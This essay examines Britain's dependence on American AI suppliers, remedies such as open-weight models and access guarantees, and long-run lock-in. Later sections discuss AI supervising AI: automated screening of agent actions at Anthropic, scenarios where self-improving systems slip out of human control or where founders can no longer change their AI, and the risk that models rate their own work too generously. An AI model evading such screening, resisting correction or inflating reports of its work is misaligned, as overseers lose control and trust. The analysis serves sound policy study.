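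Ten of the Cabinet Office's eleven AI tools use models from US companies. This count measures concentration rather than dependence, as do the counts in the financial surveys. If the eleventh tool uses a single supplier outside the US, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by country is about 8,350. The index by company would be only about 2,900 if three US companies supplied four, three and three of the other tools. A department that buys from several companies could therefore still lose ten tools if the US government ordered those companies to stop supplying it.

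Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee, has asked what level of dependency is acceptable. According to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*, her committee wants the government to decide where Britain must own a capability, where it can collaborate, and where access through a partner is enough. The committee does not want Britain to build everything itself.

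The measures described earlier suggest that a department can accept dependence for a task if the task can safely stop for longer than it would take to replace the model. A tool that summarises public consultations might be able to stop for a month and take two weeks to move to another model. A tool that watches government networks for intruders might not be able to stop for an hour, so it needs a standby that no foreign company or government can switch off. A target such as "no more than half of our tools from one country" would be arbitrary until somebody has timed the replacements.

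The events of June give some reason for calm, since the programmers in Hua's study merged almost as much work as before. Woodward and Rogoyski add that most successful cyberattacks still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords, which a country can fix without a frontier model.

They also give a reason to worry about a later cut-off. Over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company's network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. As attackers get better models, a country whose defenders lose theirs will suffer more. There is also a commercial risk, because British firms that build products on American models would always be a step behind if such blocks became frequent (Key, 2026, *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*). The June suspension was too short to test either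 risk.

### Who controlled the supply

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, whereas in the British case the government switched off a company's product. Anthropic could withhold consent to new uses of Claude, and it never gave the Pentagon the unrestricted contract it wanted, but it could not switch off the copies the Pentagon already had. The government could exclude Anthropic and threatened to compel it, although Anthropic was able to challenge the exclusion in court.

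In June Anthropic wanted to keep serving foreign customers, but an American order prevented it. The British government had even less influence, since it was not a party to Anthropic's contracts and could not overrule the order. The American government was in the strongest position in both cases, but those cases are a poor guide to what would happen if a company chose to leave a country. The company could leave without any government ordering it to, and that country's government might have no legal way to make it stay.

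The engineers had the knowledge but little say over whether their companies supplied the government. Anthropic based its case for its two restrictions on what its staff had learned from training and testing Claude. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, but OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break. Engineers could have more influence if many refused military work at once, but that did not happen in either case.

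### What the remedies remove

Governments have tried or proposed several ways to become less dependent, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | Dependence it reduces | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres at home | On computing capacity abroad | On foreign chips, cloud companies and closed models |
| Public investment in domestic firms | On foreign vendors, if the firms' products are good substitutes | On the developers whose models those firms use |
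| Open-weight models | On permission to keep using a model | On somebody to release the next one |
| Several American suppliers | On any one company | On the American government |
| A guarantee of access from Washington | On unannounced decisions | On Washington keeping its word |

Domestic computing is the remedy that people most often confuse with independence. The Tony Blair Institute recommends more of it so that Britain can use AI widely, but argues against trying to train frontier models there. The costs support that advice. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of the most advanced models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, so a country that could afford to match today's leader would need between 4 and 12 times as much money to do so two years later. A data centre in Britain may also belong to an American company. Stan (2026), in *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound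 risk*, reports that nearly every British public body depends on American cloud providers. The location of the servers would have made no difference in June, because the American order applied to foreign users wherever they were.

The Bennett School (2025), a public policy institute at Cambridge, warns that public spending on foreign AI services entrenches the dependence that the government wants to reduce. Each department that builds its work around an American model faces the switching costs that Klemperer described. Buying from a British firm doesn't help if that firm resells access to the same model.

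Open-weight models are better at protecting the work a government already does with AI than at replacing a frontier model it has lost. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared the cyber skills of Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model at the time, with those of leading closed models. In one test, the models had to exploit 41 recent software vulnerabilities. The best closed models gained full control of the program in an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a 32-step test on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

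These tests measured attack skills, many of which defenders also need to find weaknesses before attackers do. The US government restricted Fable 5 because of its cyber abilities, so open-weight models were furthest behind on the kind of work most likely to provoke another restriction. However, the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap would be smaller for an ordinary customer. Kimi K3 is also Chinese, and a ministry may not want to rely on the Chinese government to permit the next release.

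A guarantee of access would address Lovett's concern about arbitrary power more directly than any data centre would. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate such guarantees before a crisis. An agreement could require the American government to give notice before restricting access and to publish its reasons, and it could exempt essential services. Britain would still need a standby, because it could do little if the American government broke the agreement. But even three months' notice would give Britain time to move its most important tools.

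Using several suppliers helps the Pentagon much more than it helps Britain. If one American developer refuses the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon can buy from another. Britain can also switch when an American developer raises its prices or retires a model, but an American export order could stop both its old and new suppliers from serving it. To protect itself against such an order, Britain needs a second supplier outside American control or a model already running on machines that Britain controls.

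## Whether the dependence could become permanent

A second supplier outside American control would protect Britain only while such a supplier exists. Several existed in 2026. Nobody can yet observe whether that will still be true in 2040, so the long-term debate relies mostly on arguments, though researchers can already check some of the premises.

### Changing a technology early or late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, argued that people can change a technology easily when it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out through wide use, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. He gives the example of an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

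His argument is about cost and doesn't imply that anything is permanent. Countries eventually reversed the decision to put lead in petrol, for example, but it took about a century. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, when it was new, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021.

Part of the argument fits AI badly, because developers replace their models every year or two and a fault in one model has little time to become entrenched. The arrangements people build around the models can last much longer, such as a hospital's staffing plan or a degree course that no longer teaches students to write unaided. A hospital could change its model every year and still be unable to give up AI. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse and looking for mistakes early. A hospital following this advice would keep a tested backup and make sure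 some doctors stayed practised at working without AI, even when it was happy with its supplier.

### How a lead could grow

A leading developer earns more than its rivals, so it can buy more chips and hire better engineers. These give it a better model, which attracts more customers, and the developer learns from their use what to improve next. If every step in this loop keeps working, the lead grows each year until nobody can catch up.

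The link between money and models has the most support. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, reports that the company has raised $141 billion and has commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing. Few newcomers could match these sums. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* adds that big technology companies can afford short-term losses, and that cloud companies profit as the whole industry grows because developers need more and more computing.

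The links through data and talent are weaker. Developers generally don't train on business customers' data without permission, and a rival can learn from a leading model by training on its answers. Engineers can also leave to start a rival, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic in 2021. By April 2026, slightly more of Ramp's customers were paying Anthropic than OpenAI. The loop may therefore keep the number of leading developers small without keeping any one of them in the lead.

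A financial crash would not necessarily open up the market. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that earlier infrastructure booms spread their benefits widely, but AI lacks the conditions for this, whether cloud companies stay profitable or a bust leaves fewer of them. Wheeler's *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash like those in the railway industry, unless regulators act first. But people would keep the open-weight models they had already downloaded, and Princeton CITP suggests that these could support later innovation.

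### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no company won the market and no AI system seized power. The argument has five steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI will be able to do most of this work more cheaply.
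3. Companies and governments that hold back will lose ground to those that don't, so most will adopt AI even if they have doubts.
4. Once institutions need people less, votes and consumer choices may not be enough to keep them serving people.
5. Losses in one area speed up losses in others. A company with few workers, for example, can spend its profits on changing the law.

If all five are right, everyone, including the engineers who build AI, could permanently lose their influence.

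The first step is the most doubtful. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retired people have always lived among workers whom the state did need. Oil-rich countries are a closer comparison, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work. Some of these governments have never given their people much say, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a government needs its taxpayers less, although even Norway still needs workers.

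### Goals that never change

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI able to do people's mental work could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Human institutions change because leaders die, successors disagree and nobody can ask the founders what they meant. An AI system that held the institution's goals would not age, and officials could consult an exact copy of it about unclear cases. The institution could also protect the stored goals against damage. Suppose that it keeps nine copies of each digit, that each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and that the institution corrects them every year by majority vote. A digit changes only if at least five copies fail in the same year. There are 126 ways to choose five copies out of nine, so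 the chance is about

126 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁴ = 0.000000012

or 1 in 80 million. AI systems could also do the work of soldiers and officials, so the institution would not need people who might change their minds.

The argument holds only if developers can reliably give AI lasting goals and no rival is strong enough to overthrow the institution. Neither condition was met in 2026, when no developer could guarantee how its models would behave and several developers in rival countries were competing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such a lock-in is possible, not that it is likely. Kulveit and colleagues fear the opposite failure, in which no one keeps control.

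### Cheaper models and new entrants

The first argument against permanent dependence is that AI is quickly getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games over three years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

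The fall slows with age. When a model first reaches a given score, the cost of that score drops by 66 per cent a quarter. Two years later, it drops by 32 per cent a quarter. Over a year, these rates compound to:

At first: 1 ÷ 0.34⁴ = 75-fold

Two years later: 1 ÷ 0.68⁴ = 4.7-fold

Other researchers get very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that all show a fall, but they range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to as much as 1,000-fold, depending on the method and the level of performance.

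Open-weight models spread these savings beyond the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. New developers also keep appearing. Moonshot was about three years old when its Kimi K3 briefly ranked third in July 2026.

Users whose tasks stay the same gain most as existing AI capabilities get cheaper. If a 2026 model writes good enough discharge letters, a hospital will be able to get letters of that quality for less money each year. But a bank whose attackers use the newest models can't rely on last year's models for defense, and the cost of building the most advanced models is still rising.

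Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the leading developers' own models are also getting cheaper, so open models threaten them less than one might expect. Customers may well stay with the leaders because of the lower prices, but they are not locked in as long as the alternatives remain.

More importantly, a lower price for a model doesn't reduce the cost of switching to another. Suppose a firm pays £100,000 a year for a model, a rival charges half as much, and switching would take £50,000 of staff time. Switching would pay for itself in a year. If both suppliers' prices fall 13-fold a year, the firm will pay about £590 for the same work two years later. The rival would then save it only £295 a year, and switching would take about 170 years to pay for itself. The firm loses little by staying at that price, but its supplier could raise the price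 many times over before the firm had a reason to leave. Coding agents may reduce this problem by doing some of the work of switching, such as rewriting prompts and running tests.

Prices might also rise again. Nils Lehr objects in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so investors may have paid for part of the fall in prices.

### Dominant suppliers that lost their place

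IBM dominated the computer industry in the 1960s and 1970s but lost that position as people bought personal computers. Nokia sold about half the world's smartphones in 2007 and agreed to sell its phone business in 2013. Microsoft's Internet Explorer accounted for more than 90 per cent of web browsing in the early 2000s, but Google's Chrome overtook it in 2012.

IBM and Nokia fell largely because customers wanted a new kind of product. Many of IBM's old customers never left, as Farrell and Shapiro's theory would predict, and large banks still run its mainframes. The examples are also selective, since Microsoft's Windows has led the market for desktop computers for more than thirty years. A fairer test would be to list every company that dominated a technology in, say, 1990 and count how many still did in 2010. Even that result might not apply to AI if the leading developer's models invent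 the next kind of product first.

Governments have sometimes forced markets open to competition. The United States broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers switch providers and bans switching charges from January 2027. The Act makes it easier to move data, but a firm that changes AI models would still have to adapt its prompts and tests.

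Regulation can help even customers who can't leave. In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, very high switching costs raise the probability of harm only to about 0.42, compared with 0.6 when the vendor does nothing. To win the contract, the vendor must still allow enough inspection of its system, and that inspection can expose harm. Making the vendor pay for harm would give it a reason to do more, whether or not the customer was watching.

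How much regulators will need to do depends on how the market develops. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, describes four possible futures:

| | Good models become cheap to build | Good models stay expensive to build |
|---|---|---|
| Models become interchangeable | Many suppliers compete, and makers of applications gain most | A few huge producers sell much the same thing, and infrastructure companies gain most |
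| Models stay different | Specialists lead in fields where they have data that others lack | A few companies lead, and Europe can only manage its dependence |

Suppliers of chips and computing do well in all four futures, so users might still depend on them even if model developers became interchangeable. Gahntz recommends measures that would help in most of these futures, including rules that make products work together, lower costs for switching cloud providers, and public contracts for alternative suppliers.

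### How much of its own work Claude does

All these arguments assume that somebody keeps building better models, but it may not be engineers. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports from Anthropic's share filing that Claude now writes 90 per cent of its own code. The figure measures code contributions, so it does not show who decided what to build or who noticed that a design was wrong.

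Anthropic has also tried to measure how much AI contributes to its research. The Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) gives the company's figures for August. Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from 1 per cent in March, and AI worked with people on more than 90 per cent. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured. Anthropic's own models rated the work on a scale from Epoch AI. A model might rate its own contribution too generously, and changing the models that do the rating could change the results even if the work stayed the same. Researchers could check for this by asking engineers to rate a random sample of the same projects without seeing the models' ratings.

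*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's study of AI's effect on Anthropic's progress. A small team spent 11 weeks on data about models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80 per cent of the speed-up. If that means 80 per cent of the extra pace, Anthropic would have been improving its models only 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

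The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyses the tests, and the figure is 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Outsiders' access to evidence is still clearly better than in January 2026, when CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found that they relied almost entirely on patchy information that companies chose to release.

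Engineers' work is changing more than it is disappearing. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects them to write less code and spend more time specifying what a system should do, designing it and checking the result. She also expects control over the means of producing software to become more important. If more of a laboratory's know-how lies in its models, the company that owns those models keeps more of it when an engineer resigns.

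### Owners, AI systems or many more builders

If companies need their engineers less, power could pass to whoever controls the companies. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The same threat would achieve little at a company whose AI could do its employees' jobs.

A few founders and trustees would control Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, but that holding will carry no right to profits. Ordinary investors will therefore be unable to outvote the founders on these matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest elects most of the board. Other employees will get a class of shares that votes only on certain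 matters. Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will take over once enough founders have left.

Power could also pass to AI systems that nobody fully directs. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI improves itself and only computing power limits the pace. Rare faults could then become more common and harder to understand, until people lost control. Each generation passing on errors that human reviewers had missed would be enough to cause this, even if no system sought power.

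Soni reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or about 370 a second. Anthropic screened every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. People can't review actions that fast, so software must do nearly all the screening. But Anthropic's staff are still in charge as long as they can change the screening rules and stop the agents.

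The most hopeful possibility is that AI does most of the work of building models, so that small teams might make good ones and users would depend less on any particular developer. Expensive computing could prevent this, and so could a developer that kept its best research models to itself. Anthropic already limits Mythos 5 to selected partners. It could also become easy to build applications but not models, in which case many firms might write their own software and still rely on the same few models to run it.

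Disputes would help outsiders tell which of these is happening. If founders ignored a mass resignation and their models kept improving, power would lie with the founders. If founders ordered a change in their AI systems and could not get it, power would have passed to the systems. If the departing engineers built an equally good model within a year, building such models would have become easier.

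### What to watch over several years

Users are locked in when they stay although they would prefer an available alternative. To detect this, a regulator could ask the same 100 firms each year whether they would rather have another supplier, and record how many of those that say yes have moved a year later. Here is an invented result:

| | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that would prefer another supplier | 20 | 30 | 40 |
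| Of these, firms that moved within a year | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Share that moved | 75% | 50% | 30% |

The number of firms that switch hardly changes, but a growing number want to switch and can't. If only six firms had wanted to switch in 2031 and five had done so, there would have been much less switching than in 2027 but no sign of lock-in.

Four other trends would help to explain the result:

| What to measure | Trend that would indicate lock-in | Trend that would count against it |
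|---|---|---|
| Exit cost | Switching drills for the same tasks take more time and money each year | Drills get cheaper or stay level while use of AI grows |
| Workable substitutes | Fewer independent suppliers pass users' own tests | More suppliers pass, including some with separate clouds and home countries |
| Unaided skill | Scores without AI fall each year, and people need longer to regain the old standard | Scores hold steady, or recover after a few weeks of practice |
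| Ability to reverse a decision | Organisations that decide to leave a supplier or stop using AI take longer each year, or give up | Most complete the change on time |

If Collingridge is right, exit costs should rise and reversals should take longer as AI use spreads. If a lead in money, data and talent helps a company extend that lead, the number of workable substitutes should fall. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would gain support if governments and companies repeatedly failed to reverse decisions that most people wanted reversed. Measuring each trend requires several years of data, because one outage or one unusually good model could distort a single year's results.

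People usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in months, but a constant delay could hide that open-weight models were becoming a worse substitute for closed ones. Suppose that the best closed model gains 10 points a year on some test and open-weight models are six months behind, so the gap is 5 points. If both start to improve twice as fast and the delay stays at six months, the gap grows to 10 points.

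To judge whether a loss of skill is permanent, the time people need to relearn a task matters more than their score on the first day without AI. If trainees who have always used AI can reach the old standard after a month's practice, the loss is reversible. It becomes much harder to reverse once nobody is left who can teach them. That could take decades, because many people who learned their jobs before ChatGPT will still be working in the 2050s.

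A record of reversals should include plans that organisations considered and dropped. If a ministry never tries to leave its supplier because its staff say leaving would be impossible, a list of failed attempts will not include that case.

Developers could also test their own dependence on AI. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators could stop its agents for a week each year and measure how much research the staff completed. Suppose the staff completed half the company's usual amount in 2027 and a tenth in 2030. If they had done the same absolute amount of research both times, they would have kept their skills, and only the agents' output would have grown. If they had done less, the company would be losing the ability to manage without its own models.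 In both cases, an order to stop using the agents would cut Anthropic's research by a larger share in 2030 than in 2027.
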